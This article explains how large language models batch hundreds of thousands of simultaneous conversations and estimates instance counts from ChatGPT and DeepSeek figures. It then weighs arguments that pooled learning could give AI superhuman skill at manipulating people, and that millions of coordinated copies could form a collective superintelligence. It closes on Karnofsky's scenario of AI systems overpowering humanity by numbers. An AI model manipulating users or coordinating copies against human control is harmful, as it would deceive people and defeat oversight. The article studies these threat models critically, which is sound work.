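# Why running many conversations at once could carry AI systems far past human ability

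## How one AI model holds many conversations at once

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of writing and then on what counts as a good answer. A popular model may be writing to hundreds of thousands of people at the same moment. Its owner can copy it about as easily as any other large file, and could in principle train it further on what happened in all of its conversations. People can do none of this, and some researchers argue that the difference could carry AI systems well past human ability in particular domains, above all in influencing people, and that the jump could be sudden. Others see no reason to expect a jump. Both sides rely on claims about how the models work and on a few numbers, some of them rather rough.

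### Weights, tokens, context and instances

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token, or unit of text, that might come next. A token is very roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word reply takes about 400 tokens. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities it returns for a given text. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed while people use the model, although OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's weights and has several times replaced the whole model.

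To write a reply, the program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. A 400-token reply takes 400 rounds. This text, called the context, contains everything the model can take into account about a particular conversation, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the replies so far and any attached documents. The weights hold only what the model learned in training, so a new conversation begins without anything the user said in earlier ones, unless the product has a memory feature that saves notes and pastes them into later contexts.

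An instance is one running conversation or task with its own text history. Many instances can use the same weights at once because using the weights does not change them, just as many people can use the same multiplication table. A reply to a user in Lima does not alter the weights used to answer a user in Oslo.

An instance also does no computation between replies. While the user is away, the provider keeps only the stored text and perhaps some intermediate results. Reusing those results can save the system a lot of repeated work. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published for one day of its service in early 2025. Of the 608 billion tokens of input that arrived in those 24 hours, the system had already processed 342 billion (56.3%) and could load the results from disk.

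### One step, thousands of conversations

A large model does not fit on one chip, so providers split its weights across a group of chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), which benchmark AI hardware, describe how the group handles each reply in two phases. In the first phase, prefill, the chips process the whole context in parallel and store intermediate numbers for every token, which together are called the KV cache. In the second phase, decode, the chips write the reply one token at a time, reading the KV cache at every step.

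Decode is the wasteful part when only one conversation is running. The chips must fetch weights from memory before they can calculate anything, and fetching takes much longer than the calculation. SemiAnalysis gives the example of GLM-5, another large Chinese model. With a single conversation running, an eight-chip server has to move about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token it produces, and a token is only about three quarters of a word.

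Batching lets the chips fetch the weights once and apply them to every conversation that is waiting for its next token. A study guide to a lecture on the subject, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, compares this to a train that leaves the station about every 20 milliseconds, carrying whichever conversations are ready. (Pope runs the chip start-up MatX and formerly worked on the architecture of Google's AI chips.) The chips load the first layer of weights and apply it to the newest token of each conversation, then repeat this for each remaining layer. The run produces a separate list of probabilities for each conversation, and the program picks one new token from each list. Conversations whose replies are complete then leave the batch, and new ones join for the next run.

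Each conversation's calculation uses only its own saved context, so one user's text does not leak into another's reply through the batch. These separate contexts also limit the savings from batching. The chips fetch the weights once per step for the whole batch, but, as Pope explained to his interviewer, they must fetch each conversation's saved context separately. Long conversations therefore stay fairly expensive even in a full batch. In DeepSeek's service, the saved context averaged 4,989 tokens for every token written, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial English copy of the company's report.

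How full should the train be? The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 conversations in progress at once before it uses its chips well. The number comes from Pope's lecture, and the derivation is short. Let B be the number of conversations in the batch. The time for calculation grows with B, because each conversation needs its own multiplications. The time for fetching weights does not. The best use of the hardware comes where the two are equal:

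B × (active weights ÷ multiplications per second) = total weights ÷ weights fetched per second

"Active" weights come in because DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model. It divides most of its weights into blocks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A big batch will still call on nearly all the experts somewhere, so the chips have to fetch the lot. Solving for B gives

B = (multiplications per second ÷ weights fetched per second) × (total weights ÷ active weights)

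The first bracket is a property of the chip: the number of multiplications it could do in the time it takes to fetch one weight, which is about 300. For the second bracket, Pope assumes that 32 of 256 experts are active, a ratio of 8. Multiplying the two brackets, 300 × 8, gives about 2,400.

That ratio looks low. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists 671 billion total weights and 37 billion active weights for DeepSeek R1, which shares V3's design. Those figures give a ratio of about 18 and a batch of about 5,400. The formula also leaves out the time spent fetching saved context. So 2,400 is better read as a minimum, which is how Patel words it.

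He adds that running such a model for a single conversation might make computing 100 or more times less efficient. The formula supports this. With one conversation, the chips fetch only the active weights, but they use each weight once when they could have used it 300 times. Serving thousands of people together is therefore the normal and economical way to run a large model.

### How many at the same time

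No company publishes a count of its running instances, but two sets of public figures offer different ways to estimate it.

One route starts from the number of messages. If messages arrive at a steady rate and each takes a certain time to answer, the average number of answers in progress is the rate multiplied by the time (queueing theorists know this as Little's law). With 86,400 seconds in a day:

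replies in progress = messages per day × seconds per reply ÷ 86,400

A round 2.5 billion messages a day, at 20 seconds each, gives about 580,000 replies in progress at the average moment.

Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, report an exact total of 2,627 million messages a day from ChatGPT's consumer plans, averaged over the week to 26 June 2025. For July 2025, they report 18 billion a week from 700 million users. With business and university plans included, the total had passed 3 billion a day by about the same time, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item citing CNBC.

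Newer totals are harder to find. OpenAI's ongoing data release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026 but gives only shares and rankings, not an overall count. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion. If they average about 26 messages a week, as users did in July 2025, together they send about 3.7 billion messages a day. The real figure could well be higher, since OpenAI also finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It could also be lower, because the company does not say whether all of these people use the product every week.

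| Basis | Messages per day | Replies in progress at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 2.5 billion | 580,000 |
| Consumer plans, June 2025 (Chatterji and colleagues) | 2.63 billion | 610,000 |
| All plans, mid-2025 (Reporter.gr) | over 3 billion | over 690,000 |
| 1 billion users at the July 2025 rate (extrapolation) | 3.7 billion | 850,000 |

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that a reply takes 20 seconds. That is reasonable for an ordinary chat reply, since 20 seconds yields 300 words or a little more at the speed DeepSeek reported for its own service. But models that write out long reasoning before they answer can take minutes, and a one-line answer takes a moment. With the June 2025 count, 10 seconds per reply would mean about 300,000 replies in progress, and a minute would mean 1.8 million. This method can't give an estimate much more precise than several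 hundred thousand, possibly over a million.

This figure also counts only the replies that the system is writing at that instant, while a conversation stays open as the user reads and types. If users spend a minute reading and typing for every 20 seconds the system spends writing, there are four open conversations for each reply in progress, or about 2.4 million on the June 2025 figures. However, ChatGPT offers more than one model at a time, so these conversations are divided among different sets of weights, and OpenAI does not publish the split.

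DeepSeek's report provides another way to estimate the number of simultaneous conversations, without guessing the length of a reply. In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time, the company's service generated 168 billion tokens, or 1.94 million per second across all conversations. Each conversation averaged 20 to 22 tokens per second, so between 88,000 and 97,000 conversations were in progress at once, on average, split between two closely related models, V3 and R1.

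All this ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, or about 1,800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072 a day, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. That comes to roughly four cents an hour for each conversation in progress, including the cost of reading the input.

These figures come from DeepSeek itself, but they are consistent with one another. DeepSeek says that a server produces about 14,800 tokens per second when it writes and processes about 73,700 when it reads. At those rates, the day's output would occupy 131 servers and the day's input 95 or 96, for a total of about 227, almost exactly the number reported. An outside test gives some support too. The developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, served DeepSeek's model on 12 rented servers, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100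 GPUs* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server. The test used inputs of a fixed size and a somewhat different chip, and real traffic varies more, but the result makes DeepSeek's lower number easy to believe.

A server generating 14,800 tokens per second handles about 700 conversations at once. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many servers so that the servers' conversations form one large batch. Four servers together handle about 2,800 conversations, more than the 2,400 that Patel's estimate requires.

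By late 2026, the DeepSeek figures are also old and small. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the company's volume at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. DeepSeek's daily volume, repeated for a month, would come to about 23 trillion. Google's total can't be converted into a number of conversations, because it combines the tokens its models read and write. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reasonably objected that an earlier version of the statistic mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use. But even after a steep discount, 90,000 simultaneous conversations is a modest number for a large provider today.

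### What a person can manage

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it silently at about 240. In a single conversation, DeepSeek produced 20 to 22 tokens per second, or 900 to 1,000 words a minute. That is about six times as fast as people speak and four times as fast as they read.

That gap is small compared with the gap in how many conversations each can hold at once. A person can hold only one spoken conversation at a time, and few people can take part in it. In a study published in 1995, Robin Dunbar and his colleagues observed groups that formed freely in public places and found an upper limit of about four people per conversation, including the speaker. When a fifth person joins, the group tends to split in two. Dunbar's team attributed the limit to the mechanics of speaking and hearing.

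Text makes it somewhat easier for a person to hold several conversations at once. Customer-support agents who work by chat often handle two or three customers at a time, and sometimes a few more when the questions are simple. They answer one customer while another types. For the customers, the conversations happen simultaneously, but the agent is switching between them, and each extra chat means longer waits and more chances to mix people up.

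A grandmaster can keep hundreds of chess games going at once because each board shows the whole position. In 2011 the Iranian grandmaster Ehsan Ghaem-Maghami played 604 opponents over about 25 hours and won 580 of the games. He made one move at a time, and his opponents waited while he walked round. He could arrive at a table with no memory of the game and see everything he needed, much as a language model gets everything it needs from the context. Players manage far fewer games in blindfold chess, where they must keep every position in their heads. The best-known record is Timur Gareyev's 48 games in 2016. For people, holding many conversations is mostly like blindfold chess, because they have to remember each person's history, mood and half-finished argument.

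Unusually, a deployed model writes a separate text for each of several hundred thousand people at once, responding to whatever each person wrote last. A broadcaster or a novelist can reach millions at once, but the whole audience gets the same words and cannot respond and get a reply.

### Four properties that people run together

It helps to distinguish four of AI's advantages over people, because present systems have them to different degrees and arguments about superhuman ability rely on different ones. Discussions often group speed, scale and shared knowledge together.

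Speed within one conversation is the rate at which a single instance produces text. Deployed systems clearly exceed human rates. DeepSeek's ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second, and SemiAnalysis measured 340 for a single conversation running alone on the writing server. Speeding up each conversation reduces the total output across all of them. In another SemiAnalysis test, going from about 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cut each chip's total output roughly thirtyfold. An operator can therefore run fewer copies to make each one faster.

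Simultaneity is the number of instances that run at the same time, and deployed systems run them on the scale just estimated. Running more instances does not improve any one conversation, and it does not give the instances any information about each other, even when they are in the same batch on the same chips. If 50,000 users mention the same rumour in the same minute, each instance receives it only from its own user, with no sign that anyone else has mentioned it. Developers can connect instances by having them pass messages, write to a shared file or take tasks from a coordinating program. The information is then added as text to the context of each instance that receives it.

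Copying means loading the same weights onto more machines. One copy of the weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and adding copies lets a provider serve hundreds of thousands. This is routine. DeepSeek runs its models on more servers in the daytime, when demand is high, with a peak of 278 on the day it reported, and uses some of them for research and training at night. Because the company released R1's weights under a permissive licence, others can run copies too. A new copy has all of the original's skills immediately, whereas a human expert would need years to train a second expert, who would still be a different person.

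Pooled learning means updating one set of weights using the experience of many instances, so that every later instance benefits. Speed, simultaneity and copying do not produce it. A model with fixed weights can hold a million conversations today and will begin the next one with exactly the skill it had in the first. Someone has to collect the experience, work out which parts are worth learning from, and train the model on them. Deployed systems clearly have the other three properties, but how far companies already pool learning is an empirical question and somewhat disputed.

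## The argument that pooled conversations produce superhuman social skill

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published an essay forecasting what large language models would be like in 2030. In it he discusses pooled learning, an idea he credits to Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train neural networks. If a million people each talk with the same model for an hour, the model takes part in a million hours of conversation, or 114 years. Steinhardt wrote that if the model could learn from all these conversations, it could observe more about human nature in that hour than a person does in a lifetime.

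Steinhardt then applied this argument to manipulation. Con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of victims. A model that used its conversations to learn manipulation could have several orders of magnitude more practice. It might become far better than any human at manipulating someone one to one, or at writing news articles that sway the public. Steinhardt listed this under misuse, as something a person could do with such a model, and he called his forecasts a median guess that might be wrong.

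The 114 years include nights, so they slightly understate the comparison. A swindler who spent 2,000 hours a year with victims for 40 years would get 80,000 hours of practice, so a million hours is about twelve such careers.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. One model can hold conversations with a million or more people at the same time.
2. Those conversations contain usable evidence about how people respond to what the model writes.
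3. The lessons from all the instances can go into one set of weights, which every instance then uses.
4. Learning from many conversations at once wastes little, compared with learning from the same conversations one after another.
5. Skill at influencing people keeps growing with practice, well beyond the amount of practice any human can get.

It follows that a model that starts to learn this way will soon influence people much better than any human can. Steinhardt argues explicitly for the claims about numbers, sharing and efficiency, but mostly relies on the con artist example to support the other two.

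### Two routes to 2,500 years a day

Steinhardt estimated that a model in 2030 could do about 2,500 human years of learning in a day. This requires a million instances, each learning at human speed. Together they would do a million days of learning, or roughly 2,700 years, which he rounded down. He set human speed at 380 words a minute, a published figure for how fast people think, and converted it to about 500 tokens a minute. At that rate, a human day without sleep is 720,000 tokens.

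Steinhardt reached the figure of a million instances in two ways. The first starts from the many chips a developer needs to train a large model and still has afterward. He projected that the computing used to train a 2030 model would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, the same chips can run at least 1.5 million instances at once.

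The second estimate starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023, and Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text at human speed, which came to about 50,000 person-days of text every day. With twenty times the use, or some 250 million users a day, the total would be a million person-days. He thought that much use was fairly plausible, given that Facebook already had 2 billion daily users.

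OpenAI's total of more than 1 billion users is not a daily count. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) puts the weekly number close to 1 billion, seven months later than the company had projected. If one in four of those people opens ChatGPT on a given day, the daily number matches Steinhardt's figure of 250 million.

ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Assuming 400 tokens a reply, that comes to a little over a trillion tokens a day, or 1.46 million of Steinhardt's person-days. By this estimate, ChatGPT passed his 2030 figure in 2025.

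Traffic from other companies' software has grown even faster. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted that OpenAI's programming interface handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025. OpenAI has since reported more than 15 billion. At 500 tokens a minute per person, that is equivalent to 30 million people thinking at once. This estimate is too high because OpenAI's total combines the text its models read with the text they write. If output made up about 22% of the tokens, as it did in DeepSeek's service, the equivalent would be 6.5 million people. Some of this traffic also comes from tasks such as sorting invoices, which give a model no practice with people.

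Steinhardt's estimate counts the text that the model writes, but most of what the model could learn about people is in their replies, and a user may answer four paragraphs with only "ok thanks". A million person-days of output is therefore a rather poor measure of how much the model could learn. The premise that the model converses far more than any person could is still safe, since even a tenth of the 2025 volume would be 400 years' worth a day.

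### How identical copies share what they learn

Hinton explains the mechanism in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The developer puts copies of a model with the same weights on many machines. Each copy processes different data and computes how it would change its weights in response. The copies then share these proposed changes and all apply the average, which makes them identical again before the next round.

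For any one weight and N copies, the rule is

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N) ÷ N

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and three copies of the model compute changes of +0.04, +0.03 and −0.01. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three copies. The third copy's own data would have lowered the weight, but the data processed by the other two raised it. In a large model, this happens for hundreds of billions of weights. If each copy takes a single step from the same starting point, the average is the step one model would have taken if it had processed all the data itself.

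Developers already train large models in much this way. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Steinhardt's proposal applies the same procedure to live conversations with users instead of collected text. In his sketch, each running copy learns from its user and sends the change to a central server, which averages the changes.

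People can't do this because the connections in one brain don't correspond to those in another, so there is nothing to average. Hinton calls the brain's way of working "mortal computation" because its knowledge depends on one piece of hardware and dies with it. A teacher can pass on knowledge only by producing words and actions for the pupil to imitate, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

He also quantifies the difference. A spoken sentence conveys roughly 100 bits of information, according to Jason vs the Noise (2026) and the online lecture notes *Hinton*, which both report the figure second-hand. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they share their changes, the equivalent of ten billion sentences. A person speaking ten sentences a minute without pausing would need about 1,900 years to say that many.

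The comparison overstates the machines' advantage because it measures the size of the message, not how much of it is new to the receiver. If a million copies have had nearly the same conversation, they will exchange a trillion bits and learn roughly what one of them could have learned alone. 100 well-chosen bits can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject.

Hinton's other figures are lower. In a 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said that AI systems share information millions of times better than people do, and as a result know thousands of times more. Only the last figure describes what a model ends up knowing, and it is millions of times smaller than the ratio of bits. It also measures breadth of knowledge, so it does not imply that a model would be thousands of times better than a salesman at selling.

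Hinton finds the argument very persuasive. He had long assumed that making AI systems more like brains would make them smarter. In the interview passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he suddenly saw that this kind of sharing is much better than what brains have.

### The same argument for every job

Patel applies the idea to work in general. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve. A model would pick up his preferences during a session and lose them when it ended, whereas his human editors had kept getting better. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and leaving written notes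 for the next one.

This missing ability is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained in use, without a separate training run. Patel thinks its absence will hold AI back for years. Once it arrives, the copies can combine what they have learned, so one AI is in effect learning every job in the economy at the same time. He wrote that such a system might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without better methods for building and training models. The improvement would come from experience alone, so no AI would need to design a cleverer one.

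In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expands his earlier picture, imagining that within a decade or two billions of human-like intelligences on servers will copy themselves and merge what they know. He passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge about how the merging might work. Specialised agents would do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would learn from them in batches by distillation, or training to reproduce what the agents do.

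Agents that have specialised no longer have identical weights, so their developer can't simply average the changes as Hinton describes. The central model has to learn from what the agents produce, a method Hinton considers very slow when people use it. Machines can imitate on a far larger scale than any classroom allows, so the merged model might still learn much faster than a person, but Hinton's figure of a trillion bits per exchange would no longer apply.

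Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, in the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever would build what he calls a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. In his view, a superintelligence is a mind that can learn any job, and deployment is partly a period of trial and error. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to exist in 5 to 20 years.

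Patel supplied the wording of the claim that merging the instances would yield a superintelligence even without self-improving software. He described it to Sutskever as "explicitly your vision" and asked whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Sutskever did not object to the description, but he answered a milder question about economic growth. He thought growth could be very rapid, but said it was hard to know how rapid because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

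Patel later argued that the first company with such a learner could put an instance into every job. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that things would go differently. He expected companies to specialise, each spending heavily to become very good at something that its rivals would rather not learn from scratch. Sutskever therefore supports the idea of learning through deployment but is hesitant about a single merged mind that can do everything.

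### Where the sudden jump comes from

According to the pooled-learning argument, AI systems could pass people suddenly, because they already hold a million conversations at once. When someone gets learning from those conversations to work, a system will be able to learn from all of them from the start. In many other forecasts, AI systems pass people gradually, as each new model is somewhat smarter than the last.

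Suppose a million instances share the same weights, and each learns a fraction e of what a person learns in a day, counting only lessons useful to all the other instances. If these lessons add up, the shared weights would gain a million times e days' worth of human learning each day.

| What each instance adds (e) | Learning per day across a million instances |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed weights) | None |
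| One millionth of a human day | 1 day |
| One thousandth of a human day | 2.7 years |
| A full human day | 2,700 years |

An instance that learned at a thousandth of the human rate would make about nine hours' worth of human progress in a year. A million of them would together cover a 40-year career in about two weeks, provided their lessons add up. This is the best reason to take the argument seriously despite the poor state of continual learning that Patel describes, because the learning method only has to be better than nothing.

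The jump would also be limited to the skills the conversations teach. A model could become much better at dealing with people without improving at mathematics. Social skill is an especially likely candidate because a chatbot's users supply the data by talking to it, and many of them pay for the service. Steinhardt notes that AI workers in most fields would have to gather data from the outside world, which takes time and money.

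Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. He wrote in an October 2023 post, reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that this might have "some very strange outcomes". Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted at the time that he did not say what those might be. He also gave no mechanism, so the post is a well-informed person's prediction but not evidence for pooled learning in particular. Altman still seemed worried about AI persuasion in 2025. According to the episode summary of Cowen (2025), *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, accidental persuasion by AI concerns him more than an intentional takeover.

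In June, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once continual learning is solved, but in the same post he expected companies to release a broken early version first, giving everyone plenty of warning. By December he was comparing continual learning to models' ability to learn from examples in their context, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and was still improving five years later. He thought a first version might appear in 2026 and that human-level learning could take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, so that no company would gain a decisive lead.

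Two replies under the Dwarkesh Podcast post suggest what a slower start might look like. One commenter, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes developers doing further training on new data every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that efficient learning might need so much computing power that the rise to superintelligence would not be rapid.

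Neither reply fully rules out a jump. In the table, e could rise from a millionth to a thousandth over several years, and each instance would still be a very poor learner, but the pooled system would have gone from a human pace to a thousand times that. For the pooled system to improve gradually, either e has to rise very slowly or the lessons from different conversations have to stop accumulating.

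### The premises that carry the weight

One of the five premises, that AI systems can hold many conversations at once, is already true. The averaging that would share the lessons is ordinary engineering, though it still has to be applied to live conversations. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether conversations show what worked, whether their lessons accumulate, and whether more practice keeps improving skill.

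A chatbot seldom finds out whether it has persuaded someone, whereas a con artist sees whether the victim hands over the money. In ordinary training on text, each prediction can be checked against the next token, but a conversation contains no comparable check on persuasion. The user may say "good point" and change nothing, or argue to the end and come round a week later. Unless the developer can measure success, a million hours of conversation provide only more text to train on, and a model that learns to elicit polite agreement will get better at that, not necessarily at persuasion.

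Patel himself doubts that the lessons keep adding up. In his December post, he imagines the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal on the job and the next thousand learning less, and he wonders whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. Steinhardt expected the lessons to combine with little loss, since developers already train on batches of millions of tokens and the theory of the critical batch size predicts little waste below a certain size. But that theory is about how many examples a model can usefully take in per training step, not whether there are a million different things to learn about persuading people.

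The inference from practice to skill has the least support. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but even more extreme. If he is right, an hour of practice teaches a model much less than it teaches a person, and converting conversations into human years, as Steinhardt does, overstates what models learn from them. There may also be a limit to what social skill can achieve, since even a highly practised swindler can't take savings from someone who has none.

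## The argument that the number of copies is enough

A second argument does not assume that the model learns from its conversations, so it avoids the doubtful premises about practice and pooled lessons. Suppose an AI system is about as good as a skilled professional, its weights stay fixed, and its owner can run a few million instances of it. Each instance could do only what a good professional could, but a few million professionals who never sleep and all answer to one owner would be something new, and some researchers think they could be extremely dangerous. The argument depends on how many copies the available computers can run and on whether the copies would work together.

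### Speed, number and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "vastly qualitatively smarter", much as people are smarter than other animals.

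Copying supplies the members of a collective superintelligence, but it does not improve their quality. If a doctor can't recognise a rare disease, a million copies of that doctor will all miss it. Copying does not make the members faster either, although an owner can run fewer copies so that each one runs faster.

Bostrom's standard for the collective form of superintelligence is high because "any existing thinking system" includes organisations. Corporations resemble this form more than the other two, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than any existing human group. Google, with roughly 200,000 employees, does not qualify, and 200,000 copies of one good Google employee presumably wouldn't either, unless they worked together far better than Google's staff do.

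In the passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs that share a goal. Such a group would avoid the conflicts of purpose that make large human organisations inefficient. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* likewise lists perfect cooperation among the advantages of software minds, along with the ability to be copied.

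Even a perfectly united clan would struggle with work that it can't divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom answers that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough group of competent AI engineers might design a smarter system even if none of them was exceptional.

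### How many copies the training chips can run

Steinhardt based one of his estimates of a million instances on the chips a developer still has after training. He illustrated the calculation with OpenAI's GPT-3. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Producing one token takes a single forward pass, or one run of the calculation through the weights, which for GPT-3 is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The computing used in training would therefore pay for

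3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes

At Steinhardt's human thinking speed of 500 tokens a minute, and with 525,600 minutes in a year, that comes to

9 × 10¹¹ ÷ (500 × 525,600) ≈ 3,400 years

So OpenAI could have run 3,400 copies of GPT-3 at human speed for a year. Because the copies wouldn't stop for sleep or weekends, that would equal about 15,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

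The number of copies is so large because training takes so much computing. For each token of training text, the program makes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computing. Training therefore uses about three forward passes' worth of computing per token, enough for the model to later write about three tokens for every one it was trained on. Developers who train on more text can run more copies afterwards.

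For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under a rule known as the Chinchilla scaling law, developers get the most from extra computing by enlarging the model and its training text in equal proportion. Each then grows with the square root of the computing, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too big for its training budget, and correcting that adds another factor of four:

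3,400 × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million years

Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of good text and for models possibly generating some of their own training material. His final forecast was 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He lowered his central estimate for the growth in text from 180-fold to 100-fold, which would put the total nearer 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. The range covers only the middle half of the outcomes he considered likely, and he thought it was probably still too narrow.

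The calculation counts only arithmetic, but a server must also fetch each conversation's saved context to write replies, so the training chips would run fewer copies than the formula implies. But the owner could rent more chips, which Steinhardt thought might raise the number of copies tenfold if the owner had a strong enough reason.

### Trading copies for speed

An owner may prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones. Steinhardt estimated that engineers could replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast by spreading the calculation over more chips. The fast copy does the work of only k² of the originals, so total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls by four fifths.

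Steinhardt expected a 2030 model to run at five times human speed. He estimated that its developer would have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. The same chips could instead run 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's thinking in about three days.

His own illustration is far more generous, with 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days. But that would use as much computing in three days as all of training, which may have taken the chips as long as 1.2 years. On the same chips, the agents would have to run in 150 successive groups of 2,400, which would take just as long.

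Steinhardt's estimate of how much total output falls as each copy gets faster also looks optimistic. Under his formula, making each copy ten times faster should cut total output roughly threefold. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, it cut output thirtyfold. Steinhardt assumed a different arrangement of chips, so the test doesn't refute him, but speeding up copies on current servers clearly reduces total output much more than his formula implies.

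### Estimates for today's chips

By late 2025 some estimates were already higher than Steinhardt's for 2030. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, concluded that OpenAI had enough computing for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI systems can already do. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the article, calls the estimate a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Steinhardt was forecasting a much more capable model, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that his prediction has come true early.

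Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use, does roughly as much as an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already complete. At that rate, one chip running day and night would do the work of about eight experts on 40-hour weeks. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting only AI agents that work a full week on their own instead of waiting for the next instruction. It argues that the world's chips could support far fewer of these than most people expect, though the number is growing faster than they expect.

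Any such count goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At these rates, OpenAI could run nearly 40 times as many equally good workers after a year if it used all the gains to run more copies.

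A developer is unlikely to use all its chips to run copies, because it also needs them to train its next model, run bigger models and let each instance reason for longer. An owner gains from another copy only if its work is worth more than the chips' other uses, and copies will probably be given the most valuable jobs first. Estimates of how many copies could run are therefore better read as upper limits for the chips they count. Still, a company that could run tens of millions of copies would have millions even if it used only a tenth of that capacity.

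### Karnofsky's population of AIs

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that human-level AI systems could overpower humanity by numbers alone. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AI systems might want to do this and asks what would happen if they tried.

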